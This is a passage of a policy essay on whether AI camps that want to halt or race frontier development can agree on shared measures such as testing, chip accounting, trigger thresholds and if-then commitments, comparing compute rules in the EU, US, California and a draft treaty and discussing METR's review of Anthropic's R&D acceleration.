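Stix and Maas argued that policymakers who see experts quarrelling may treat them as competing interest groups and ignore them all. They compared three older cases. In 2003, a public dispute between two leading figures in nanotechnology left people with a caricature of the field. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to set common standards for research on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to agreed policy goals, built links with Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare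 the ground for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Three chosen cases are thin evidence that unity caused the successes, but they make it plausible that quarrelling does harm.

They then judged that people often exaggerated the division in AI policy. Present problems can affect how vulnerable a society is to later ones, and rules written for today's systems may stay useful for longer than critics expect. They proposed setting aside any real disagreement that remained if nobody was likely to resolve it soon and both groups faced an urgent practical problem.

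They suggested four areas for agreement:

- **Publication of research.** Both groups could support more care about misuse, one because of criminals and disinformation, the other because of the open development of much more powerful systems later.
- **Military AI.** Campaigners from both groups had already worked together on international rules.
- **Public debate.** Both groups need a society that can tell true information from false.
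- **Personal autonomy.** Limits on hidden manipulation would protect people from present surveillance, and would make it harder for one group to impose its values permanently.

Stix and Maas also noted that such an agreement could break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. It is a stopgap, and settling early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another. They acknowledged that other people might not share their belief that AI policy was urgent.

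In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) made a similar case about Washington, where "doomers" worried about catastrophe and "ethicists" worried about present harms. They recommended measures that each group could support for its own reasons: expert staff for government, better ways of measuring AI systems, independent auditors, a public register of incidents, disclosure by developers, and clear rules on liability.

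The argument is harder to extend to halters and racers. The groups in these proposals competed for attention, but both wanted AI regulated, and a law against biased algorithms would not keep people worried about superintelligence from getting what they wanted. A halt, however, would prevent the racers from achieving their goal. Arnold and Toner also wanted their coalition to stand up to technology companies and investors who said regulation would hand leadership to China. A coalition of halters and racers would include people who make that argument.

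The two conditions that Stix and Maas set also apply to halters and racers. Neither side is likely to convert the other soon, even if some people change their views, and both think time is short. The risk of a sudden breakdown is different, however. Two groups of researchers might discover years later that they disagree about some new question, whereas a halter and a racer already know that their agreement will end when an evaluation finds a dangerous ability in a leading American model. The argument therefore supports only measures that are worth having before then.

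### Option value

Something has option value if it lets people choose later, when they know more. *"Muddling Through"?*, a University of Utah teaching page on Lindblom, draws on his work to advise policymakers to "enlarge, not close, future options". In AI policy, the argument for keeping options open depends on how long policy instruments take to build.

When Arnold and Toner wrote, the American agencies responsible for AI were short of money and skilled staff. Developers carried out nearly all the detailed risk assessments of their own systems, often through improvised attacks that other people could not repeat and compare. A government cannot fix this in the week it learns of a dangerous model, because it must first raise salaries, hire people and develop methods of measurement. According to RAND, no company could achieve the highest level of weight security in 2024. Chip records are also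 hard to reconstruct, because an inspector who starts in 2028 would have to look for chips that smugglers moved in 2025.

People with opposed forecasts could agree to pay for the same testing programme. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm in an emergency that came too suddenly to build it from scratch. It is worth the money if the chance of such an emergency is above 5% (1 ÷ 20). A halter might see a 30% chance that the government will need to prove a model too dangerous to build on, which makes the programme worth $6 billion. A racer might dismiss that but see a 10% chance that the armed forces will urgently need to check a model for sabotage, which makes it worth $2 billion. Both should support the programme, without having to accept each other's forecasts. However, the calculation assumes that neither loses anything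 if the other decides how to use the programme, which people who want to settle the purpose first dispute.

Tests and security would be useful in a halt, a slowdown or a race. They would have some value even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, since companies would still have trade secrets and customers would still want to know whether a product works. But the argument from option value favors some measures and camps over others. It counts against open weights, since nobody can undo publication. The diffusion camp can reply that secrecy also closes options, because a few companies may become too powerful to challenge. A halter could go further and say that the most valuable option is never to build superintelligence, since that option is lost once someone builds it, but this would be an argument for an end.

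### Precise measures and ambiguous agreements

An obvious objection is that the agreements that unite the most people tend to be the vaguest. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) treats agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" as crucial to making constitutions. In his 1994 lectures, he observed that legislators have often managed to create large regulatory agencies only by requiring rules to be "feasible" or "reasonable", or to provide "a margin of safety". People outside the agreement then have to decide what these words mean. In AI policy, they would be officials, possibly appointed by a later president.

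Stix and Maas feared the same outcome. They thought a commitment to "responsible AI development" could be worse than none, since it would discourage people from arguing about principles without obliging anyone to do anything. They proposed agreeing on something concrete, such as a certification scheme with specified tests. Sunstein's account of the speed limit answers the objection in the same way. Drivers who accept the limit don't say why, but the limit itself is a specific number, 60.

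The remedy of precise wording can drive away supporters whom vague wording would have kept. Sunstein's agencies show that the alternative to a vague law may be no law, and an agency with a vague mandate can at least hire experts and collect evidence. Vague wording may therefore be worth accepting for a testing centre. It is harder to accept for a power to stop training, where nearly everything depends on how officials interpret the words.

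The treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It* contains both precise and vague wording. Its rule on reporting chip clusters is precise enough that someone who wants to halt AI development and someone who wants to race ahead could check compliance against the same list. The rule on pausing training runs is much vaguer, so the two would have to agree on what should worry an inspector.

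## The case for settling the purpose first

Some people would rather have no measure than one whose purpose is still open, even though they may have nothing against testing models, counting chips or guarding weights. They expect someone else to end up in charge, and they want to settle what that person may do with the power before they help create it. People with opposite aims share this worry. Halters fear that tools built for safety will end up serving a race, while racers and the diffusion camp fear that tools built for security will turn into a licensing system that protects the largest companies.

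### Safety tools in a race

If the halt camp helps to create all three shared measures and then loses the larger argument, it would have helped to build what it wanted to prevent. A centre that can measure how well a model breaks into computer networks can also advise the armed forces on which model to use. A laboratory at RAND's highest level of security would depend on intelligence agencies, which would then be well placed to direct its work. A complete list of chips would help an inspector look for a secret training run, but it would also show a government how much computing power it could gather for its own project. Official testing might also reassure voters who would otherwise have called for a stop.

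One response is to name the purpose before proposing a policy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. The group, which forecasts AI development, notes that people might want this for many reasons and chooses to focus on minimizing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. That choice affects the details of the policy. A government that slowed AI down to protect jobs could exempt military models, but one that wanted to reduce existential risk could not, since a military model might be the most dangerous. A government that slowed down only to make use of a comfortable lead over China would speed up again when China got close, whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

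### Security tools as licences

Race and diffusion advocates mostly express their fear as a charge of regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President Vance had already suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors.

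Sacks was more specific in March 2026. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, quotes him as saying that Anthropic wants a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". Under such a regime, companies would need permission to release a new model or to sell AI chips anywhere in the world. He was describing how he expects two of the shared measures, evaluations and compute controls, to work once officials run them. He also conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological rather than commercial. His objection does not depend on bad faith, because a sincere safety rule can still drive out small competitors.

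It can do so because much of the cost of complying is the same for large and small companies. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, so it would spend about 0.03% of that on compliance. A startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. Sacks also expects models to wait for approval while Chinese companies face no such delay. A dispute about ends underlies these practical complaints. Sacks thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" and says Amodei thinks it is too powerful to distribute.

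Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and help their smaller competitors, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Kahn agrees, noting that San Francisco regulates restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but the comparison is limited because restaurants don't have to wait for a federal test before changing their menus.

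The exemptions are also open to dispute. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he accepts that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would pass the threshold in less than twelve days, and more startups will be able to afford that as computing gets cheaper. So even if a law exempts small companies when it passes, whoever can change the threshold or leave it unchanged decides how long the exemption lasts.

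Sacks would rather not give anyone that power. In September, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported his view that the laboratories could slow down on their own without asking for anything in return, and that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline them. Under product liability, people harmed by a product can sue its maker. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he suggested that fears of AI were "becoming a panic". Liability has a fairly settled purpose and puts no official in charge of releases. But it mostly works after the harm, so it offers little protection against a disaster so severe that no lawsuit is possible afterward.

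Others on the right are also suspicious. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own proposed rules on every frontier company, and reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### Companies that pace themselves

Some people who want much more regulation than Sacks does also distrust the companies' proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere and that his three steps sound appealing in the abstract, but thinks they amount to letting the AI industry regulate itself. In his view, all three steps benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He adds that Amodei is not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

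Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to bank supervisors. Karpf answers that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that matching those salaries would require money from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. If the evaluators earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees doing similar work beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects something like the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

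Amodei's November principles partly address this objection because they would write embedded evaluators into law, and a law could impose fines. Lawmakers would still have to decide who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and what they can do when a company ignores them. People who disagree about the purpose of the evaluations will want different answers to those questions.

An agreement among companies to slow down raises a similar problem. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree on, might prevent a coordinated pause. The companies have therefore asked for an exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call "a ruse". That suspicion could be justified even if the legal obstacle is real, because if the leading companies all delayed their next models,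 they would avoid some expensive competition as well as give safety researchers more time. For the first few months, outsiders might be unable to tell whether the agreement was a safety pact or a cartel.

### Holding both narratives at once

In August 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argued that the conflict over ends was already visible in policy. It said two narratives had driven AI policy for four years. In one, AI might escape human control, so the world should slow down and act together. In the other, AI is a race between nations, so the United States should speed up and hold China back. The group thinks the narratives have directly conflicting implications, yet many leading companies and officials want to believe both.

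Its example from government is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order credits American innovation to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, but asks companies to give security officials access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Critics complained that the officials would use classified benchmarks, with no written standards and no way to appeal. A company would struggle to appeal against a result without knowing what the test was meant to establish.

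The group uses Anthropic as its example from industry, contrasting the July petition for an international effort to pace AI, which would need China's cooperation, with the company's wish to deny China advanced chips. It calls this combination incoherent, which is too strong. Individual employees of several companies signed the petition, so it was not Anthropic's policy. And Amodei's argument that a lead gives democracies room to slow down may fail, but it is not contradictory.

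The criticism is more persuasive as a warning that the two aims may diverge, for example if China offers to accept limits in return for chips. The group prefers another narrative, in which AI is part of a global digital economy connecting the United States and China, and markets limit how fast AI develops. This is close to the diffusion camp's position.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economists call alliances like these "bootleggers and Baptists," after a 1983 paper by Bruce Yandle. In 1976 Yandle went to work for the American government reviewing proposed regulations, and expected to teach regulators some economics. But many of them already knew it, and some companies were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove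 of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for a day. Regulators are content too, because the laws are easy to administer.

The bargain works because closing the liquor stores gives each group what it wants. But Baptists want people to drink less, and bootleggers want them to drink bootleg liquor. Their interests would conflict as soon as the police had to decide how hard to pursue illegal sales.

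In Sacks's version of the AI debate, Anthropic is the bootlegger and people worried about catastrophe are the Baptists. But other camps have similar alliances. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and its allies on open weights include people who don't want a few companies to control AI. The theory gives us a reason to look for someone who profits from a measure, but we can't use it to judge whether the measure is bad. A Sunday closing law might reduce drinking even if bootleggers voted for it. Yandle later called his own theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

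Yandle thought such coalitions made regulation hard to remove, though new technology, changed prices or new information could weaken the coalitions. The public argument for a rule can also change while the alliance survives. Dudley, who had worked under several administrations, reviewed the theory in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) and found that the kind of "Baptist" argument that wins varies greatly from one administration to another. A testing centre founded to prevent catastrophe could therefore keep its industry supporters under a president who cared only about beating China.

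### Coalitional drift and deliberate ambiguity

Legislators who create an agency have to worry about two kinds of change. Officials may depart from what the legislators wanted, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift. In 1989 Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle drew attention to coalitional drift, in which a law moves away from its founders' bargain as power passes to other people. They saw a trade-off between the two, because making an agency easy for today's legislators to supervise also makes it easy for later ones, including those who opposed the original law.

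In *Designing Agencies*, Gersen (2011) explains that politicians who fear this may insulate an agency from future political control. In one study he cites, state legislatures used insulated boards more when their political future was more uncertain. Founders can also try to fix an agency's direction through its procedures, for example by deciding who must have a chance to comment on its rules. The evidence for this is mixed. When the federal agency that ran Medicare consulted the public on a new payment system, it responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the people the system was supposed to benefit.

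Legislators can also set deadlines for new regulations. MacDonald and McGrath, in *A Race for the Regs*, expect a party that controls both Congress and the presidency to do this so that agencies write the rules before control changes. In AI policy, a pacing coalition might use a deadline to get its testing rules written before a race-minded president takes office. It might also give the testing centre a board with fixed terms, so that a hostile president could not redirect it, but this would make the board harder for a friendly president to correct.

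Factions sometimes leave the conflict in the law on purpose. Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, imagine a coalition whose members agree on most of a clean-air bill. One faction insists on protecting the air without exception, and the other on permitting some pollution where the air is still clean. If they can't compromise, they may write both positions into the law, or neither, and let courts and officials decide. Jorgensen and Shepsle compare this to choosing an even chance of $100 over a certain $50. The factions can revise the law if they dislike the result, though that won't help if the mistake is irreversible.

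Richard Matland (1995), a political scientist, sorted policies into four types by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict they cause. The table adds an example from AI policy to each type.

| Type of implementation | Conflict | Ambiguity | What mostly decides the outcome | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Money and staff | Protecting weights from terrorists to a stated standard |
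| Political | High | Low | Power to enforce the policy | A fixed limit on the size of training runs |
| Experimental | Low | High | Local conditions and who takes part | Developing better tests |
| Symbolic | High | High | The strongest coalition where people carry out the policy | A power to pause "worrying" training runs |

The judges Sunstein describes at least agree on a verdict. If the camps gave officials an undefined power over dangerous models, they would continue their dispute inside the agency, where fewer people would be watching and the winner might depend on who had appointed the director.

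### When agreement makes sense: an illustration

A simple model with invented numbers can show when it is reasonable to accept that risk. Suppose an instrument is worth +10 to the camp that controls its use and −6 to the other camp, and having no instrument is worth 0 to both. If p is the chance that camp A gains control, the instrument's expected value is:

- 10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6 for camp A, which is positive when p is above 0.375
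- 10(1 − p) − 6p = 10 − 16p for camp B, which is positive when p is below 0.625

If p is between 0.375 and 0.625, both camps can rationally agree without settling what the instrument is for. At even odds, each expects to gain 2.

Suppose that losing control is worth −12 instead of −6. Camp A's expected value becomes 22p − 12, so it needs p to be above 0.545. Camp B's becomes 10 − 22p, so it needs p to be below 0.455, and no value of p satisfies both. They might still agree if each thought it had a 60% chance of control, since each would then expect to gain 1.2. But those chances add up to 120%, so at least one camp would be overestimating its chance.

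The difference depends on whether the winner's gain is larger than the loser's loss. If it is, the camps have a net gain to share on average. If the loss is larger, the instrument makes them worse off on average, whatever each camp's chance of winning, and at least one camp would refuse it if it had an accurate forecast.

Measures with limited and reversible uses, such as a centre that tests models but cannot block them or a public register of incidents, resemble the milder case. Racers might find the reports irritating and halters might find them inadequate, but neither side would suffer much if the other controlled these measures, and an election could reverse that control. A power to license or stop the largest training runs is closer to the harsher case. Halters may believe that racers would use it to approve a superintelligence that kills everyone, while racers may believe that halters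 would use it to hand China a permanent lead.

Whether to accept the instrument depends on the odds as well as the stakes. If a halter expects people like Sacks to keep the White House and gives the halt camp a 20% chance of control, then even in the milder case the instrument is worth 16 × 0.2 − 6 = −2.8 to the halter, who should refuse it. This is a reasonable ground for insisting on settling the purpose first, even for someone who isn't suspicious of compromise in general.

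### The cost of waiting

The model assumes that both camps lose nothing by going without the instrument. People who want to agree on measures now would reject that assumption. Suppose each camp sees a 20% chance of an emergency before they settle the purpose, and would lose 20 points in one without the instrument. Going without is then worth −4 to each camp. Even if losing control means a loss of 12 points, camp A should agree if p is above 0.364 and camp B if p is below 0.636. Agreement becomes possible again whenever each camp's expected loss from going without exceeds 1 point.

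*Radical Optionality*, by the legal researchers Winter and Bullock, argues that governments that wait until the risks and benefits are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Officials might then have to choose between doing nothing and banning far too much, and neither would satisfy someone who had held out for a careful agreement about purpose.

The reply is less convincing to a halter who expects racers to control the instrument during the emergency. Tests would help little if the people reading the results had already decided to continue. Keeping options open also isn't entirely neutral about ends. Winter and Bullock assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance. Many halters would dispute that, at least for superintelligence.

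But holding out for a stated purpose may not protect them much. Trump's June order disclaimed any intention to create a licensing requirement, yet ten days later the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models using export controls, a power it already had and would have kept whatever was promised about the new testing arrangements. A camp could spend years getting the purpose it wants written into a new policy, go without the policy in the meantime, and still see officials use an existing power for the purpose it had feared.

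## Fixing the conditions of use in advance: the case for it and the test of trigger thresholds

The camps can agree on an instrument along with when it applies, who decides that it applies, and what happens then. That way, they don't have to either trust whoever ends up in charge of it or refuse it until everyone shares a purpose. For instance, a halter and a racer might agree that a developer must stop training for six months if a named evaluator finds that its model can design its own successor without help.

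The racer and the halter can both favor a rule like this without persuading each other, because they expect different futures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the racer would lose 20 points from a stop and the halter would gain 20. The racer sees a 5% chance that any model will meet the condition in the next few years, and so expects to lose 1 point. The halter sees a 50% chance and expects to gain 10. In return, the halter promises not to oppose the sale of models below the threshold, which the racer values at 3 points and the halter counts as a loss of 4. Overall, the racer expects to gain 2 points and the halter 6.

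The bargain is a kind of bet, and the side that loses may not want to honor it. If an evaluator finds such a model, the racer faces the full loss of 20 and has a strong incentive to argue that the test was faulty or that the situation with China has changed.

### If-then commitments, sunset clauses and automatic rules

People in AI policy call a promise of this form an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer would need safeguards strong enough to stop people from using it that way, and would delay the model until they were in place. Nobody has to pay for the safeguards until there is evidence of the danger.

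A trigger condition has to be specific enough for someone to check whether it has been met. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic wanted laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, which no system could yet do. It also reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Models "begin" building their successors somewhere between those two conditions, and two honest people could disagree about whether that has already happened.

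A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. In AI policy, a sunset clause would determine which camp has to win the next vote. If a halt expires after two years, halters need a new majority to renew it, while racers only have to block one. Without an expiry date, racers need a majority to lift the halt.

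An automatic rule is meant to apply without anyone getting to decide, but its makers can still relax it. In 2011 Congress created a committee to find budget savings. The same law provided that if the committee failed, large cuts would hit both military and domestic spending, so that both parties would want to avoid them. The committee failed anyway, and the cuts began in March 2013 as the law required, but by the end of that year Congress had passed another law softening them. The makers of an automatic stop on AI training could relax it too, and the pressure to do so would be greatest when a rival was close behind.

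### Incomplete contracts

Economists have a general reason to doubt that better drafting can solve this problem. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's 1986 paper, which founded much of the theory of incomplete contracts, starts from the observation that no contract covers every case. The parties can't foresee everything, and writing down even what they do foresee is costly. A court may also be unable to check the facts on which a clause depends. When something happens that the contract doesn't cover, the outcome depends on who has the right to decide, which Grossman and Hart called the residual right of control. Anyone who cares about the outcome should therefore bargain over that right as hard as over the clauses.

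This has already happened in AI. Officials who chose training compute as their measure in 2023 assumed that training mostly determines what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers when it reasoned for longer before replying. That extra reasoning uses a lot of computing power, but none of it counts as training compute.

The If Anyone Builds It draft allows for surprises by giving officials residual rights. The director-general of its international agency could change the limit on training runs immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's executive council approved it. The council would first try for consensus, but after 24 hours a majority of those voting could decide. It would have fifteen members with one vote each, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council,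 who would have no veto. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough to tighten or loosen the limit for the whole world, so a racer who had accepted the limit as written would still have to worry that it might change.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives the right to fewer parties. Its council would begin with only the United States and China, partly so that they could change the terms quickly. Any change would presumably need American consent, which a racer might prefer, but it would also need China's.

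Incomplete agreements are still worth making, because a clause that settles most cases leaves officials fewer to dispute. How much this helps depends on which cases remain. An agreement that covers every model except the one that might be a superintelligence leaves the harder part of the camps' disagreement unresolved.

Some halters also object to waiting for a trigger at all. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft acknowledges that governments may prefer smaller steps that preserve the option of stopping later. It advises against this because, in its view, the situation is already out of hand and unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late. Its writers' colleagues are nevertheless working on proposals for governments that choose smaller steps.

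### Four choices in a trigger

Anyone who writes a trigger has to choose what to measure, what level is too high, who certifies that a developer has reached it, and what happens then. The camps can agree on three of these and still disagree about the fourth.

What to measure depends largely on when regulators want to act. They can act on training compute before a run begins, on dangerous abilities once there is a model to test, and on harm only after people have used the model. Halters are willing to stop some harmless models to get an early warning, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather wait for evidence of harm.

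The level of a threshold matters mainly in relation to existing models, because a limit below the current frontier amounts to a halt, while one far above it serves only as a warning of something that may come later. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, although they estimate that two 2025 models had already exceeded that, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

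Companies know the most about their own models, but they have the most to lose by certifying that one has crossed a threshold. A government official has less information and may work for a president who wants a particular answer.

The consequence of crossing a threshold can range from filling in a form to a worldwide ban. People who would disagree about a ban at 10^26 FLOP may accept a reporting requirement at 10^25 FLOP without much argument.

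### Compute thresholds and a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 operations as its main threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 (2025) are in force, while the If Anyone Builds It treaty is only a draft. The table compares what the four would require of a developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

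| Rule | Threshold (training FLOP) | Who certifies | Consequence | A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Above 10^26 | The developer, reporting to the government | Disclose training plans, security measures and test results | No report |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | The developer, notifying the European Commission | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights | All these duties apply |
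| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26, including later training | The developer | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Not covered, unless later training doubles the total |
| If Anyone Builds It draft | Approval from 10^22, ban above 10^24 | An international agency with inspectors | Wait for approval, or do not train | Prohibited |

Suppose the developer has ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at full capacity. The run would pass 10^22 FLOP after 17 minutes. Under the treaty draft, a developer planning even a run of that size would have had to report it beforehand and submit the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, but the agency could extend that period any number of times.

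None of this would help with a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is fifty times the draft's ceiling and would pass that ceiling after about 28 hours. The draft allows larger runs only if two-thirds of the executive council approve an exception, for purposes such as medicine or self-driving vehicles. The developer could not avoid the ceiling by starting from an existing model either, because the draft counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, which has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

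After eleven and a half days the run would pass the European threshold. The developer would not have to stop training, but if it wanted to sell the model in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it would. The law would then presume that the model poses a "systemic risk", though the developer could argue that it does not. If the Commission found the safeguards inadequate, it could fine the company or restrict the model's sale.

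The run would finish on day 58, at half the computing threshold set by the 2023 American executive order. The order also covered very large computing clusters, but this cluster would have a tenth of the capacity needed to qualify. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations. If this were such a model, the run would use 500 times that amount.

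SB 53 uses the same figure of 10^26 but also counts later fine-tuning and other training. If the developer used another 5 × 10^25 FLOP to teach the model to reason and write code, any further training would bring it under the law. Most of the duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

All four thresholds become less strict over time if nobody lowers them. Scher and colleagues assume that the operations needed for a given result fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would match one of about 1.35 × 10^27 FLOP using late-2023 methods (5 × 10^25 × 27), which is more than thirteen times the threshold Biden's officials chose. Whoever can revise the number therefore has a good deal of power. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new act of parliament, while California's legislature would have to pass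 another law.

The treaty draft backs its ceiling with the sixteen-chip limit on unmonitored hardware, but its other rules have no similar backing. At full speed, sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and a century to reach 5 × 10^25. But they could reach 10^22, where reporting begins, in about a week. Inspectors might therefore miss small violations of the reporting rule but could still prevent large runs.

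Halters and racers could both accept the European consequence at the American level, since disclosure is a small burden for a large company and gives the government advance notice. A halter would take the notification as a reason to stop the run, while a racer might use it to work out how far ahead the country was. The treaty's ceiling leaves less room for interpretation, so a racer would not sign it.

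### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Compute thresholds indicate danger only indirectly. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI development, which is closer to what worries people in the field. The company can meet it by either observing or expecting such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models.

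Three months earlier, Anthropic had reached a different conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August said AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

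METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So two groups that had access to the same document and agreed about the immediate danger could still disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

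METR also made its own assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

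METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

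A government could not easily run an automatic rule on these figures. If the threshold were 2, the estimate of 1.9 would fall short, but the interval around it includes values on both sides of 2. The result would also depend on whether the rule counted all acceleration or only the part that AI causes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. AI alone would then have made progress roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast as before. If the rule measured lines of code instead, Anthropic would have passed 2 long ago.

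Outsiders cannot settle the matter by looking at the evidence themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, and even a halter might not want to publish instructions for speeding up AI research. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement, and METR's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. Economists who study contracts would recognise the difficulty, since Anthropic and METR had both seen facts that they could not prove to anyone else.

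Halters and racers could agree to measure acceleration, since both would want to know the result. A halter would want training to stop before AI took over the research, so a doubling would suggest that little time was left, but a racer could welcome it. Aschenbrenner's case for an American sprint rested partly on the prospect of automated researchers making years of progress in months, which would make it even more important for the United States to reach that point first. A shared threshold for acceleration would therefore commit the two sides to very little unless they had also agreed on what to do when it was crossed.

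### The 14-day wait and the 60-to-90-day speed limit

The consequence Amodei proposed on 30 November would be a mandatory wait before companies use a new frontier model to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that he recommended a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic voluntarily adopted 14 days. Anthropic's wait covers only research meant to make future models more capable, so its staff can use the new model for safety and security work from the first day.

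He compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison makes sense if AI keeps shortening the time between models. When a new generation takes six months, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by a third at most. If automation cut the cycle to one month, the same wait could triple its length.

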